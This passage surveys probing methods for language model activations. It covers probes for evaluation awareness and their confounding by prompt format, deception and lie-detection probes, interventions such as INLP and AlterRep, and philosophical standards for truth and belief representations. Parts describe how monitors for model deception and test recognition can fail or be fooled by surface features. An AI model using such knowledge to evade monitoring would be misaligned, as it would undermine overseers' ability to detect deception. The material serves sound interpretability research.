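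The floor is this high partly because the two classes of test prompts look very different. The "testing" prompts are synthetic multiple-choice questions about the model's own situation, and the "deployment" prompts are real user requests. A classifier that only counted words separated them with an AUROC of 0.993. Words such as "choice" and "would" indicated a test, while "write" and "me" indicated a real request. (The classifier trained on labelled examples from this benchmark, which the difference-of-means direction did not, so the two scores are not a fair contest.)

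Such differences affect activations in many directions at once, so that a random direction is likely to pick up some of them. Noël gives an approximate formula:

d′² ≈ (distance between the class averages)² / (total variance within the classes)

AUROC ≈ Φ(d′/√2)

Here d′ is the gap between the classes along a typical random direction, in standard deviations, and Φ is the cumulative normal distribution. If the ratio in the first line is 0.0625, d′ is 0.25 and the AUROC is 0.57. The formula predicted this average AUROC for a single layer of these models, and random directions scored 0.60. Choosing the best layer raises the score further.

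*Is Evaluation Awareness Just Format Sensitivity?* (Devbunova, 2026) showed the effect of format even more clearly by treating format and purpose as separate variables. Devbunova first trained a probe on Llama-3.1-8B with the usual contrast between benchmark questions and casual user requests. The probe classified 98.8% of benchmark questions as evaluation, but also 94.5% of user requests that another model had rewritten in benchmark format. When the training data included both formats for both purposes, that error fell to 7.2%, and the share of casual evaluation prompts that the probe recognised rose from 0% to 100%. The 100% may overstate the probe's accuracy, because all the casual evaluation prompts came from one collection of dialogues, and the probe could have learned its style.

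The content-free floor measures what the scoring procedure gives to a direction without relevant content. It doesn't measure how much simple features of the text could predict. Garg (2026), in *How High Is 0.6?*, proposes a floor of that second kind, together with a ceiling:

share of headroom = (probe R² − floor) / (ceiling − floor)

The floor is the best R² achievable from chosen simple inputs, and the ceiling is the best achievable from the full input. Garg trained small transformers to combine the results of simulated scientific studies, then probed them for the studies' total precision. On a new kind of data, the probe's R² fell from 0.64 to 0.40, but the ceiling also fell, from 0.82 to 0.47, and the floor rose from 0.01 to 0.09. The probe's share of the headroom between floor and ceiling was therefore 0.78 before and 0.82 after, so the model was extracting about the same share of the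 available information. A protocol could report both this floor and the score of random directions, since a direction might beat random ones and still detect nothing beyond word choice.

### The published claims after correction

Chaudhary and colleagues' claim that the signal grows with model size survives the one correction Noël could apply. Noël estimated that the inflation from taking the best of many layers is about 30% of a typical score, but found that it barely depends on size. Subtracting it lowered the correlation from +0.600 to +0.561. Noël didn't apply the test with sign-flipped directions because it would have required running all 15 models, the largest of which has 70 billion parameters. No one has repeated the comparison with many framings, which would be the most direct test of the claim.

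Manek's main claim was that the best layer moves from late in small models to early in large ones. In Qwen2.5, it was 96% and 97% of the way through the models with 1.5 and 3 billion parameters, but 2% and 3% of the way through those with 14 and 32 billion. Noël concludes that the method can't establish such a shift. The AUROC is often nearly the same over many layers, so small changes in the test items can move the maximum a long way. When Noël resampled the items, the best layer ranged over 26% of a typical model's layers, and over 83% in the worst case. The shift in Qwen2.5 is larger than either figure and could be real. Chaudhary and colleagues also found an early peak in the 32-billion model, at layer 2, although they used the same questions and test prompts. A better report would show how often each layer is best across resamples.

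Even if the early peaks are real, they may not reflect awareness. The 14-billion-parameter model's best score came at 2% depth, which is layer 1 of 48, and Manek recorded activations before each layer's attention step. If the layers are numbered from one, as the paper states, the probe read the token vectors before any layer had added context, so it can only be responding to the words in the prompt. That result would not support Manek's suggestion that larger models might represent the test context more abstractly and therefore earlier.

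### Limits of the experiment and evidence from other probes

Noël's study concerns a measurement, not whether models recognise tests. A model could recognise them perfectly and still get an unstable score from this method. Its main estimates also rest on only four models. Kishore's simulation shows how imprecise such estimates can be: with three models, the variance between them was estimated at 0.077, with a 95% confidence interval from 0.020 to 4.136. Noël repeated the experiment on two more families, recalculating the Qwen2.5 coefficient so that all three would be comparable:

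| Family | Models | Range of correlations with size | Positive | Model's share of variance | Coefficient, one framing |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5 | 4 | −0.988 to +0.939 | 58% | 0.8% | 0.012 |
| Qwen3 | 6 | −0.622 to +0.999 | 67% | 3.2% | 0.067 |
| OLMo-2 | 4 | −0.843 to +0.995 | 83% | 13.1% | 0.263 |

Every family has both positive and negative coefficients, none of them close to 0.80. The model's share of the variance is 16 times as large in OLMo-2 as in Qwen2.5, so the 0.8% shouldn't be treated as typical of probes. Most framings gave a positive trend in all three families, which fits the result of Chaudhary and colleagues better than a negative trend would.

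The coefficients also depend heavily on which models a study includes. With one framing, the coefficient for comparisons across families was 0.00002 for seven models. Adding three models from SmolLM2, a family with no model above 2 billion parameters, raised it to 0.640. Noël rejects the higher figure because SmolLM2 differs from the other families in size as well as origin.

Another limit is that Noël designed the framings instead of sampling them from what researchers write. Kishore points out that a rewording which changes the property being measured is a new instrument. A certification exam and a monitored safety trial are both tests, but a model might reasonably represent them differently, so some of the variation between framings could reflect real differences in meaning. A protocol would have to define the property narrowly enough to determine which framings count.

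A high coefficient wouldn't prove that the score measures the right thing. When Noël expressed each score relative to its content-free floor in the seven-model analysis, the coefficient rose from 0.123 to 0.484. But on the main four-model set, two models scored below their floors on average, so part of what had become reliable was how much lower a model scored than a meaningless direction did.

Prompts have a large effect on some trained probes too. In *One Probe Won't Catch Them All*, Natarajan, Jain and colleagues (2026) trained 2,000 logistic-regression probes to detect deception on Gemma 2 9B. The pair of instructions used for training, one honest and one deceptive, explained 70.6% of the variance in performance, compared with 2.7% for the choice of layer. On Llama 3.3 70B, the figures were 71.0% and 5.8%. Many of the instructions described different kinds of deception, such as bluffing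 or concealment, so these figures reflect changes in meaning as well as wording.

Simple rewording can matter much less. The lie-detection probe in *Did you lie?* (2026) reads a model's activations as it answers a follow-up question about its last message. Asking whether the message was honest or truthful, instead of whether it was a lie, lowered the median balanced accuracy (the average of the accuracies on lies and on honest answers) only from 0.82 to 0.79. Which wording worked better varied by model, so the choice of question could still change the ranking of models with close scores.

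Trained probes on carefully matched data can also give a consistent size trend. Wu and Wei (2026), in *Scaling Laws for Safety Probes*, tested 20 models from five families with up to a million labelled examples per task. The examples came in pairs that differed only in the words that determined the label. For true and false statements, the error (1 − AUROC) in Qwen2.5 fell from 0.18 at 0.5 billion parameters to 0.056 at 72 billion, close to the formula

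error = 0.15 × N^(−0.22)

where N is the number of parameters in billions. The error fell with size in the other four families as well, by 7% to 24% for each doubling. For jailbreaks (prompts designed to get around a model's safety training), Wu and Wei placed harmful and harmless requests inside 261 different wrappers. Both requests in a pair had the same wrapper, so the probe couldn't use the wrapper to tell them apart.

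## Intervention experiments on whether models use what probes find

A probe can read a property from a model's activations even if later layers never use it. Some philosophers hold that a state represents something only if the system uses that state. To test for use, researchers change the activations and check whether the output changes.

### How information can be readable but idle

A hypothetical model computes its output as 2x₁ + 0x₂, where x₁ and x₂ are the two numbers in its activation. If x₂ is 1 for past-tense sentences and −1 for present-tense ones, a probe can read the tense without error, but changing x₂ would not affect the output.

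Information in a transformer can go unused simply because of where it is. A decoder's last-layer activations are used only to predict the next token, so information that a probe finds there at the words of a question can no longer influence the answer. A protocol that averages last-layer activations over a sentence therefore includes a good deal of information that the model can no longer use.

A model can use information even when probes for it score poorly. *Causality ≠ Decodability, and Vice Versa* (2025) studied image transformers that count objects. In the middle layers, replacing the activations at the objects' positions changed the answer, even though probes recovered little about the count from them. In the final layer, probes could read the count from the activations at those positions, but replacing them no longer affected the answer. Millière describes probing as giving an upper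 bound on the relevant information a model could use, but that holds only if the probe finds all of that information.

### Properties the training task did not need

Ravichander, Belinkov and Hovy (2020), in *Probing the Probing Paradigm*, trained sentence encoders on a task where one property could not help, then probed for that property. The task was natural language inference, which means deciding whether one sentence follows from another, contradicts it or does neither. They trained one set of encoders only on pairs whose main verbs were both in the past tense (69,652 pairs), so tense was the same for all three answers. They compared these encoders with others trained on the same number of ordinary pairs, and repeated the experiment for whether the subject, and the object, was singular or plural.

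Across four encoder designs and three properties, holding the property constant never lowered probe accuracy by more than 2.6 percentage points. For tense, a recurrent network that averages its states scored 82.8% when tense was held constant and 82.9% when it was not, compared with 50% for guessing. Much of this accuracy came from the pretrained word vectors the encoders started with. When the same design started from random vectors and was trained on the full ordinary data, its score for tense fell from 82.5% to 61.4%.

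The scores may also be equal because tense hardly helps with the ordinary pairs either. The filtering was also imperfect, since the rule for tense agreed with the probing dataset's labels only 89% of the time. To avoid both problems, a second experiment by Ravichander and colleagues trained encoders to judge whether two strings of a's and b's begin with the same letter, after inserting a "c" into a random half of the strings. The "c" was unrelated to the answer, but a probe could still detect it with accuracy well above chance.

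As the encoder in this experiment grew from 10 to 600 units, its accuracy on the task stayed about the same, but the probe got better at detecting the useless "c". The probe's input also grew, so the encoder may not be the only cause. Either way, a wider model can get a higher probe score for a property even if the property is no more useful for its task.

### Amnesic probing

Elazar, Ravfogel and colleagues (2020), in *Amnesic Probing*, tested use directly by removing a property from BERT's activations and measuring how well BERT could still predict words. Their removal method, iterative nullspace projection (INLP), works as follows:

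1. Train a linear classifier to predict the property from the activations.
2. Remove from every activation the part that lies along the classifier's weights.
3. Train a new classifier on what is left and remove its directions too.
4. Stop when a new classifier does no more than one point better than always choosing the most common label.
5. Pass the remaining activations to BERT's word-prediction step.

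For a single weight vector w, step 2 turns an activation h into

h′ = h − [(w · h) / (w · w)] w

If w is (3, 4) and h is (2, 1), then w · h is 10 and w · w is 25, so h′ is (2, 1) − (10/25) × (3, 4), or (0.8, −0.6). The classifier's score for h′ is 3 × 0.8 − 4 × 0.6 = 0, and it would be 0 for any other h too. A classifier for 41 labels has 41 weight vectors, so each round can remove many directions.

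Removing directions may worsen a model's performance whatever information they contain, so Elazar and colleagues removed the same number of random directions as a control. The table shows results for the last layer when the input includes the word BERT has to predict. BERT's accuracy before any removal was about 94%.

| Property | Directions removed | Probe accuracy | Word prediction after removal | After random removal |
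|---|---|---|---|---|
| Type of grammatical dependency | 738 | 76.0% | 7.1% | 12.3% |
| Part of speech, 45 tags | 585 | 89.5% | 12.3% | 56.5% |
| Part of speech, 12 tags | 264 | 92.3% | 61.9% | 89.7% |
| Named entities | 133 | 93.5% | 83.1% | 92.6% |
| Start of a phrase | 36 | 85.1% | 94.2% | 93.8% |
| End of a phrase | 22 | 83.1% | 94.3% | 93.9% |

Phrase boundaries are the clearest case of information that a model encodes but does not use. Probes find them with 83% to 85% accuracy, against about 59% for always choosing the most common label, but removing this information does not hurt the model's performance. Across the six properties, the rank correlation between probe accuracy and the effect of removal was only about 0.09, though six properties are too few to estimate it well.

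Part of speech seems to matter, because removing the 12 tags lowers accuracy by 28 points more than removing random directions does. The evidence for dependencies is weaker than the drop in accuracy from 94% to 7% suggests. Removing them takes out 738 of the 768 dimensions in BERT's activations, which destroys nearly all the information, and removing random directions instead lowers accuracy almost as much.

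Another control gave the removed label back to the model as an extra input and retrained the prediction step. Accuracy recovered fully for the 12 tags but only to 73.8% for dependencies, so the removal had taken more than the label. (Retraining alone adds three or four points.)

A null result also applies only to the layer where the information was removed. When Elazar and colleagues hid the word to be predicted and removed phrase boundaries from earlier layers, removal from the middle layers had the largest effect, so the model may have used the boundaries before the last layer. Later layers can also restore what an intervention removes. When the words were visible, removing the 12 tags from any of the first seven layers lowered probe accuracy in later layers by only 6 to 13 points.

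### Removing too little or too much

Amnesic probing depends on the classifier finding the property and nothing else. Kumar, Tan and Sharma (2022), in *Probing Classifiers are Unreliable for Concept Removal and Detection*, prove that this can fail even when some numbers in the activation depend only on the property and separate its classes perfectly. If other numbers happen to correlate with the property in the examples that are hardest to classify, a classifier trained to maximise the gap between the classes will give those numbers some weight, because this widens the gap.

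Suppose an activation's first number encodes profession and its second encodes gender, and the model predicts profession from the sign of the first. A gender classifier should have weights (0, 1), but because of a correlation in the data it learns (1, 2). Now remove its direction from two people with the same profession:

| | Before removal | After removal |
|---|---|---|
| Person 1 | (1, 3) | (−0.4, 0.2) |
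| Person 2 | (1, −3) | (2, −1) |

The model originally did not use gender and predicted the same profession for both people. After gender information is removed, it predicts different professions for them, so its predictions now depend on gender. Its accuracy also falls, which under amnesic probing would count as evidence that the model had used gender before the removal.

To check this on real text, Kumar and colleagues trained classifiers that could not have learned to use a given property, then applied INLP to them. One classifier detected contradictions between sentences, and the property it could not use was the presence of words such as "no" or "never". Whenever contradictions and these words were correlated in the data used for removal, enough rounds of INLP reduced the classifier to guessing. Removing random directions would not reveal this error, because random directions rarely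 line up with a correlated feature. Giving the property's label back to the model, as Elazar and colleagues did, is a better check.

Canby, Davies and colleagues (2024), in *How Reliable are Causal Probing Interventions?*, measure both kinds of failure. Their test case is BERT's choice between "locks" and "lock" in sentences like "the boy with the keys … the door", where the verb must agree with "boy" and not with "keys". They edit the number of the subject, then use separately trained validation probes to check what the edit did:

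- Completeness is how close the validation probe's prediction comes to the goal. If the edit should make the subject plural and the probe then gives "plural" a probability of 0.9, completeness is 0.9. If the edit should erase number altogether, the goal is 50–50, and a remaining probability of 0.8 for "singular" gives a completeness of 0.4.
- Selectivity here means how little the edit changes the prediction for another property, the number of "keys". It is 1 if nothing changes and 0 if the prediction changes as much as possible. (This is unrelated to Hewitt and Liang's selectivity.)
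- Reliability is the harmonic mean of the two, 2CS/(C + S), which is low if either is low.

Each method has a strength setting, and the table gives results for BERT's last layer at the setting with the highest reliability.

| Method | What it does | Completeness | Selectivity | Reliability |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AlterRep | flips the value, linear | 1.00 | 0.72 | 0.83 |
| FGSM | flips the value, non-linear | 0.89 | 0.40 | 0.55 |
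| AutoAttack | flips the value, non-linear | 0.84 | 0.37 | 0.51 |
| PGD | flips the value, non-linear | 0.73 | 0.39 | 0.51 |
| INLP | removes the value | 0.33 | 0.78 | 0.46 |
| RLACE | removes the value | 0.30 | 0.78 | 0.43 |

AlterRep uses the same classifiers as INLP but moves each activation to the opposite side of their boundaries instead of projecting it onto them. Canby and colleagues suggest that this works better because it has a natural counterpart in language. Swapping "boy" for "boys" changes the grammatical number, but no English sentence has a subject without number. The validation probes therefore never saw activations without number, and their predictions for such activations may mean little, which casts some doubt on the measurement.

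The non-linear methods were the most reliable in layers 1 to 9, and AlterRep was the most reliable in layers 10 to 12. Researchers who used one method at every layer could therefore mistake a change in the method's reliability for a change in what the model uses.

Interventions sometimes give clear evidence that a model uses the information a probe finds. In the last layer, most settings of AlterRep reduced BERT's accuracy on verb agreement from 98.6% to almost zero. Millière reviews work in which editing BERT's information about relative clauses changed its choice of verb in the way English grammar predicts.

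### Truth probes and self-reports in recent models

Much larger models can also make little use of information that probes read accurately. *Decodability is Not Causality* (Tiwari, Davis and colleagues, 2026) studied a truth direction in Gemma-2-9B-Instruct while the model followed an instruction to answer true-or-false questions deceptively. The direction separated true from false statements with an AUROC of 0.98, but removing it changed only 18.1% of the model's answers.

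To see which parts of the direction mattered, they used a sparse autoencoder, a network that rewrites each activation as a sum of a few features from a learned list, here of 16,384. They ranked the features by how closely each lines up with the probe's weights and by how strongly a small change in each affects the model's preference for "True" over "False". The top 200 of the two rankings had only 22 features in common, though chance would give about 2. They then removed sets of 16 features:

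| Features removed | Answers changed | Relative shift in probe score |
|---|---|---|
| Largest contribution to the probe's score | 17.6% | 0.40 |
| High in both rankings | 12.1% | 0.05 |
| Closest to the probe's weights | 6.1% | 0.16 |
| Strongest effect on the model's preference | 5.4% | 0.06 |
| Random | 0.8% | 0.00 |

Tiwari and colleagues conclude that a probe's weights alone don't identify the features a model uses. The first row suggests this is less damaging to probes than the paper's title implies. Its 16 features were chosen using both the probe and how active each feature is, and removing them changes nearly as many answers as removing the whole direction. A feature that lines up perfectly with the probe can still have no effect if it is rarely active.

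The changes also had little to do with honesty. In a check on 800 statements, 86 of the 90 changed answers went from "True" to "False", and accuracy fell from 40% to 33%.

Other studies also find that probes can succeed where interventions fail. *Representation Without Control* (2026) looked in a Gemma model for the realization effect, people's tendency to take different risks after a paper loss than after a realized one. A linear readout could recover the relevant condition from the activations, but using it to steer the model failed. *Emergent Vision-Shaped Thinking in Text-Only Reasoning through Multimodal Training* (2026) studied Chameleon-7B, a model for images and text. A probe could tell navigation problems from logic problems at every layer, largely because their vocabularies differ, but interventions worked only in a limited range of layers. The layer with the best probe score is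 therefore not necessarily the right one for an intervention.

Probes can also be compared with the model's own answers. In *A Closer Look at Language Model Introspection*, Rubin, Timmel and colleagues (2026) gave OLMo 3 32B nine numbered sentences and added a vector to its activations for one of them. They asked the model which sentence's activations they had altered, and trained a linear probe to answer the same question from the activation at the last token, with a chance accuracy of 11.1%.

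| Stage of training | Probe | Model's answer |
|---|---|---|
| Before training | 37.2% | – |
| After 8.4 billion tokens | 98.3% | 11.1% |
| Released base model | 99.1% | 89.6% |

The probe's score barely changes between the last two rows, while the model goes from guessing to answering mostly correctly. Comparing these two checkpoints by probe score alone would miss that improvement. The probe has an advantage because it learned from 288 labelled examples and the model had none. At the earlier checkpoint, the model may have guessed because it had too little training to answer questions in this format.

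The gap also depends on the intervention. When Rubin and colleagues added the vector at layer 6 instead of layer 0, the released model's accuracy fell from 89.6% to 37.7%. The researchers acknowledge that even the correct answers don't show that the model used the features the probe had found. *Can LLMs Introspect?* (2026) adds that if an intervention changes behaviour, the representation has an effect, but the model doesn't necessarily have introspective access to it.

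Protocols also need to define what counts as the model's behaviour. Muthya Sudheendra and Srivastava address the difference between decodability and behaviour for logical validity in *When decodability is not enough* (2026). Models' answers about validity depend on how researchers ask. In *How Language Models Conflate Logical Validity with Plausibility* (2025), Qwen 3 and Gemma 3 models judged validity with 81% to 91% accuracy when they answered directly. When they could reason in writing first, all ten models in the study exceeded 89%. The same probe score could therefore be well above the model's own accuracy under one prompt and about equal to it under the other.

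### Aligned probing

Most intervention studies cover one or two models. In *Aligned Probing*, Waldis, Gautam and colleagues (2026) compared probe scores with the toxicity of the output in more than 20 OLMo, Llama and Mistral models. They gave each model a text to continue, measured the toxicity of the text and the continuation, and probed the model's layers for both values.

The models encoded toxicity strongly, particularly in the lower layers. Models that encoded the toxicity of the input more strongly tended to produce less toxic output, and the study reports both correlational and causal evidence for this. Results varied between kinds of toxicity, such as threats, so a single toxicity score would hide some differences.

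This design directly tests whether models with different probe scores also behave differently. The correlation could have other causes, because models from the same family share much of their training. For the same reason, 20 models from three families provide fewer than 20 independent cases. Safety training might also make a model both better at detecting toxic input and less likely to continue it. The causal evidence therefore matters more than the correlation.

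### Comparing interventions across model sizes

If the same intervention changes 20% of one model's answers and 5% of another's, the first model may rely more on the property, or the intervention may have been stronger in that model. Using the same raw strength in both models does not solve this, because activation scales differ so much between models.

Rubin and colleagues set intervention strength relative to the typical length of activations at the same layer, so a strength of 4 means adding a vector four times that long. They warn that equal strengths do not guarantee equal disruption. One reason is that many models normalise activations before a layer processes them. If the added vector is perpendicular to the original activation, rescaling shrinks the original to 71% of its size at strength 1 and to 24% at strength 4. A model that rescales at a different point will respond differently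 to the same strength.

Model width also affects comparisons between models. A random direction has a typical overlap of 1/√d with any particular direction in a model of width d. This is 2.8% at a width of 1,280 and 1.1% at 8,192, so random vectors of the same relative length disturb any one feature less in the wider model. Removing 36 directions likewise takes out 4.7% of the dimensions at a width of 768, but only 0.4% at 8,192. Elazar and colleagues warn against comparing their own experimental settings because the number of removed directions differs, even though all the settings used a single model.

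Researchers could make a better comparison by adjusting the intervention's strength until completeness is the same in each model, say 0.9, and then comparing the effects on output. They would also need to report the side effects, using selectivity and a random intervention of the same size. *Inference Time Causal Probing in LLMs* (2026) calculated completeness, selectivity and reliability for both Pythia-70M and Llama-3-8B-Instruct, so the measures can be applied to models that differ more than a hundredfold in size. But each model needs its own validation probes, so researchers would still face the problems of comparing probes at this step.

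Tiwari and colleagues checked for side effects, and all the model's outputs remained valid answers. The features high in both rankings had a larger effect than those closest to the probe's weights, even though they made up less of the activation's length (5.7% compared with 13.9%), so the size of the change can't explain the difference.

Counting changed answers can misrepresent how strongly an intervention affects different models. Suppose the log-odds of "True" over "False" are 1 in one model and 3 in another, and an intervention lowers both by 2. Only the first model's answer changes, although the effect on both was equal. If larger models are more confident, counting changed answers will make them seem to rely less on the property. Reporting the shift in log-odds avoids this.

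*Linear Representations of Hierarchical Concepts in Language Models* (2026) shows that results can be hard to interpret without such matching. The study decoded relations from several models, such as which category a word belongs to, then edited those relations and measured the effect on the predicted words. Llama models with 3 and 8 billion parameters scored fairly high on both decoding and causal effect, while Qwen3 14B often had reasonable decoding accuracy but a low causal effect. The larger model may rely less on the decoded relations, or the edits may have changed its representation less completely. Qwen3 14B also comes from a different model family, so the difference can't be attributed to size.

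## Philosophical arguments on when a probe shows a representation

If a probe can read a property that a model never uses, whether the model represents that property depends on what "represents" means. Machine-learning researchers often call any internal state of a network a representation. Philosophers of cognitive science usually reserve the word for states that help explain what a system does. Harding (2023), in *Operationalising Representation in Natural Language Processing*, took three conditions that many of those philosophers accept and described how to test each one:

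- Information: the activations carry information about the property.
- Use: the model uses that information to perform its task.
- Misrepresentation: an activation could, at least in principle, get the property wrong.

A successful probe is evidence only for the first condition. To test the other two, researchers have to change the activations, and they then use probes to check what each change did.

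### The three conditions in one example

Harding imagines a version of BERT that classifies sentences as grammatical or ungrammatical. It wrongly rejects "John danced waltzes across the room", and a researcher suggests that it took the noun "waltzes" for a verb. With invented numbers, the tests would go as follows:

1. Information. Train probes to tell nouns from verbs. They succeed on new sentences, so the activations carry the information. For "waltzes" in this sentence, they give "verb" a probability of 0.9.
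2. Use. Take a sentence that BERT classifies correctly, such as "Mary sang songs in the kitchen", and change the activation for "songs" until the probes give noun and verb 0.5 each. BERT's probability for "grammatical" falls from 0.95 to 0.6, which suggests that it was using the information.
3. Misrepresentation. Change the activation for "waltzes" until the probes give "noun" 0.9. BERT's probability for "grammatical" rises from 0.2 to 0.8, which supports the researcher's explanation. If BERT still rejected the sentence, the mistake would probably have another source.

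The second and third tests count only if the change doesn't affect other properties, so Harding recommends training probes for those properties too and checking that their predictions barely change. The output also has to change in the expected way. Suppose a model completes "the man with the children" with "is" 99% of the time and "are" 1%. If erasing the subject's number makes the two equally likely, the model was using number. If the model switches to "was" and "were" in the same 99-to-1 ratio, the erasure has affected something else.

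The third condition also affects how to interpret ordinary probe scores. When a probe wrongly labels "waltzes" a verb, either the probe has misread the activation or BERT has misrepresented the word. Both count as errors in the accuracy score, so a model that misrepresents grammar more often can score lower even if its activations are just as readable.

Harding's conditions would require a protocol to name a task and report a successful probe, both kinds of intervention, and the side effects on other properties. Later layers might decode a property in several ways, so each intervention should work on several probes that could plausibly stand in for those layers. The projection in amnesic probing falls short of these requirements because it targets only linear decoding and does not protect other properties.

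### Othello-GPT and the dispute over error

In *Representation in large language models*, Yetman (2025) proposes four conditions that are together sufficient for a system's internal state to represent a feature: the state carries information about the feature, the system can exploit that information, doing so enables robust behaviour related to the feature, and the state plays a causal part in that behaviour. Behaviour is robust if it survives small changes in circumstances.

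Yetman's main example is Othello-GPT, a transformer trained on millions of move lists from the board game Othello, with no information about the rules or the board. At its best it made legal moves 99.99% of the time. After training on data that lacked a quarter of the game tree, it still reached 99.98% on ordinary games, which memorising games could not explain. Nanda and colleagues later trained a linear probe to read each square's state from the activations. When they flipped a square in the activations from "yours" to "mine", the predicted moves changed to fit the altered board.

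This case also satisfies Harding's third condition, because after the flip the activations misrepresent the real board and the model plays for the wrong position. However, whether linear probes work depends on the labels. They worked with "mine", "yours" and "empty", but an earlier team that used "black", "white" and "empty" had succeeded only with non-linear probes. Late in a game, when almost every empty square is a legal move, the model often computes its next move before the state of the board, so how much it uses the board state can vary even within one task.

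Yetman leaves error out of the conditions. A map of Toronto that gets the highways right and everything else wrong still works for a driver who stays on the highways, so errors in a representation need not cause failures. This is a good objection to Harding's test, since correcting the side streets would not improve the drive, but a weaker one to the condition itself, which requires only that error be possible, and the map clearly contains errors.

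Harding ties representation to one task. Yetman disagrees with this too, arguing that a map should help explain trips between any two points in the city. A protocol based on Yetman's conditions would therefore need several tasks that involve the property. Such a protocol is harder to apply across model sizes, because a small model may fail some of the tasks outright, leaving no performance for an intervention to disrupt.

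Backup mechanisms complicate tests of whether a model uses a representation. Yetman compares them to a simultaneous grease fire and lightning strike that burn down a house, where preventing only one would not have saved it. He suggests removing each candidate cause in turn, but if no single removal changes the output, the candidates may be backups for one another or may all be irrelevant. Researchers can distinguish these cases by removing the candidates together.

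### Truth probes and negated statements

The best-known philosophical criticism of probing concerns probes for truth. In *Still No Lie Detector for Language Models*, Levinstein and Herrmann (2023) rebuilt Azaria and Mitchell's truth probe, a small non-linear network, on the 60-layer model LLaMA 30B. They trained it on true and false statements about subjects such as animals and cities, then tested it on scientific facts and on negated statements such as "The earth doesn't orbit the sun". The table gives the probe's accuracy, where guessing would score about 50%.

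| Layer | Facts | Negated facts | Negated facts, after training with some negations |
|---|---|---|---|
| 52 | 81.0% | 37.3% | 60.1% |
| 56 | 82.1% | 37.3% | 56.8% |
| 60 | 82.6% | 40.8% | 52.6% |

For the last column, the training data also included the original facts and 550 negated statements about companies. Levinstein and Herrmann concluded that the original probes had probably detected a feature that merely correlates with truth in simple sentences.

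A hypothetical model whose activations each consist of two numbers shows how a probe can do worse than guessing. The first number is positive when a statement is true, and the second is positive when the statement would be true with any "not" removed.

| Statement | Activation | Score along (1, 2) |
|---|---|---|
| Paris is in France (true) | (1, 2) | 5 |
| Paris is in Italy (false) | (−1, −2) | −5 |
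| Paris is not in Italy (true) | (1, −2) | −3 |
| Paris is not in France (false) | (−1, 2) | 3 |

A difference-of-means probe trained on the first two statements gets the direction (1, 2), which ranks those statements correctly but reverses the negated pair. The first number alone separates true from false across all four statements, so this model does encode truth in a form that covers negation, but nothing in the training data favoured that form over (1, 2).

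Real models show a similar pattern. *Testing the Limits of Truth Directions in LLMs* trained probes on Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct's activations for simple statements about cities. The probes' AUROC on negated statements was close to 0 in layers 4 to 10, but probes in the middle layers generalised well. *LLM Probing with Contrastive Eigenproblems* (2025) found perpendicular directions in Llama-2 for the truth of the statement, the truth of the claim without "not", and the presence of a negation.

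The failure in the last column of Levinstein and Herrmann's results may have a similar cause. The 550 negated statements made up only about 3% of the training data, so replacing a feature that worked on the other 97% would have reduced the probe's training error only slightly. Their conclusion about these particular probes is well supported, but it does not extend to what the model encodes.

Bao, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Probing the Geometry of Truth*, attribute probe failures to the models instead. They trained four kinds of probe on ordinary statements about six topics and tested them on negated statements. The probes failed on all six topics for Llama-2-7B, passed on four for Llama-3.1-8B and five for Llama-3.1-70B, and passed on all six for the instruction-tuned 70B model. The researchers concluded that more capable models represent truth more consistently.

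That trend is weaker evidence than it looks, because the researchers counted any AUROC above 0.5 as a pass and read only one layer per model. For Llama-3.1-8B they used layer 12, which *Testing the Limits of Truth Directions in LLMs* identifies as a transitional layer. At that layer, the general truth direction and the one that reverses under negation explain about equal shares of the truth-related variance, and the general one dominates only in later layers. Reading a later layer might have raised the smaller model's score.

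A protocol for probing truth should therefore include negated statements in both training and testing, and report results for every layer. *The Anatomy of a Truth Direction* (2026) uses a suitable design, in which each fact appears as a true affirmative, a false affirmative, a true negation and a false negation.

### Properties that coincide with truth

Levinstein and Herrmann also argue that better data can't fully solve the problem. Researchers can label only settled claims, and most settled truths are also commonly believed, easy to verify online and accepted by scientists. A probe that detected any of these properties instead of truth would do well on the same test. Researchers can separate some of these properties from truth. TruthfulQA, for instance, contains questions whose popular answers are false, so if a probe trained on other data favoured the correct answers, it would not simply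 be detecting common belief. But experts usually accept those answers, so a probe for expert opinion would also do well.

Dropping the labels does not help. The method of Burns and colleagues trains a probe on pairs consisting of a statement and its negation. It rewards the probe for giving the two statements probabilities that add up to 1 and are far apart:

loss = (1 − p₁ − p₂)² + (the smaller of p₁ and p₂)²

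A probe that gives 0.97 to every sentence without "not" and 0.03 to every sentence with it has a loss of only 0.0009, even though its outputs don't depend on whether the sentence is true. A probe on LLaMA 30B's last layer came close to this, with average outputs of 0.968 and 0.035 and an accuracy of 55.2%. More generally, for any property P, the probabilities of "true and P" and "false or not P" add up to 1, so consistency alone cannot single out truth.

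### Yetman's reply

Yetman accepts that a probe may have found a correlate of truth, but argues that its success still shows that the activations carry correlational information about truth. Similarly, early visual areas of the brain respond to patterns on the retina, yet their activity carries information about objects.

The reply is sound only for a stated set of texts. In the invented model, the second number predicts truth perfectly for statements without "not". Across all four statements it does not predict truth at all, because it is positive for one true and one false statement and negative for the other two. Retinal patterns are a good guide to objects because the link between them is fairly stable in ordinary life, but in the model, adding "not" to a statement reverses the link between the second number and truth.

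Yetman also says that one failed probe is poor evidence that information is absent, but that the failure of every probe tried is strong, though defeasible, evidence. The first point fits the negation results. The second overstates what failed probes can show. By the data-processing argument, the activations almost always contain the information in some form, so the failures show at most that those probes can't extract it. A network can also use information that probes barely detect, as the image models that count objects do. The strength of the evidence from a failure depends on the number of layers and probe types tried and on the size of the test set, so a protocol should require all three to be reported with any null result.

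A decoder can no longer use its last-layer activations at earlier words, even if a small, simple probe succeeds on them. Yetman infers that the model itself can exploit the information when such a probe succeeds, but this doesn't hold here.

### Standards for belief

A truth probe could pass all these tests and still not show what the model believes. Levinstein and Herrmann give the example of an investor whose uncle is always wrong about stocks. The investor makes accurate forecasts by reversing the uncle's advice, but those forecasts aren't the uncle's beliefs. A probe might likewise compute the truth from activations that the model uses differently.

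*Standards for Belief Representations in LLMs* (Herrmann and Levinstein, 2024) sets out four standards, and a state can meet each one to varying degrees.

| Standard | Requirement | Possible test |
|---|---|---|
| Accuracy | The readout is mostly right about things the model should know | Use settled facts that were common in the training text |
| Coherence | It is consistent across negation, combination and rewording | Compare "the cup is to the right of the dog" with "the dog is to the left of the cup" |
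| Uniformity | One method of reading works across subjects | Train on cities and test on plants |
| Use | The model relies on the state as it would on a belief | Push "umbrellas help keep people dry" towards false and see whether advice about rain gets worse |

AUROC does not measure whether a probe's probabilities are coherent. A probe that gave every true statement a probability of 0.9 and every false one 0.4 would rank them perfectly, but its probabilities for a statement and its negation would add up to 1.3 instead of 1. A protocol would have to report these sums as well as the AUROC.

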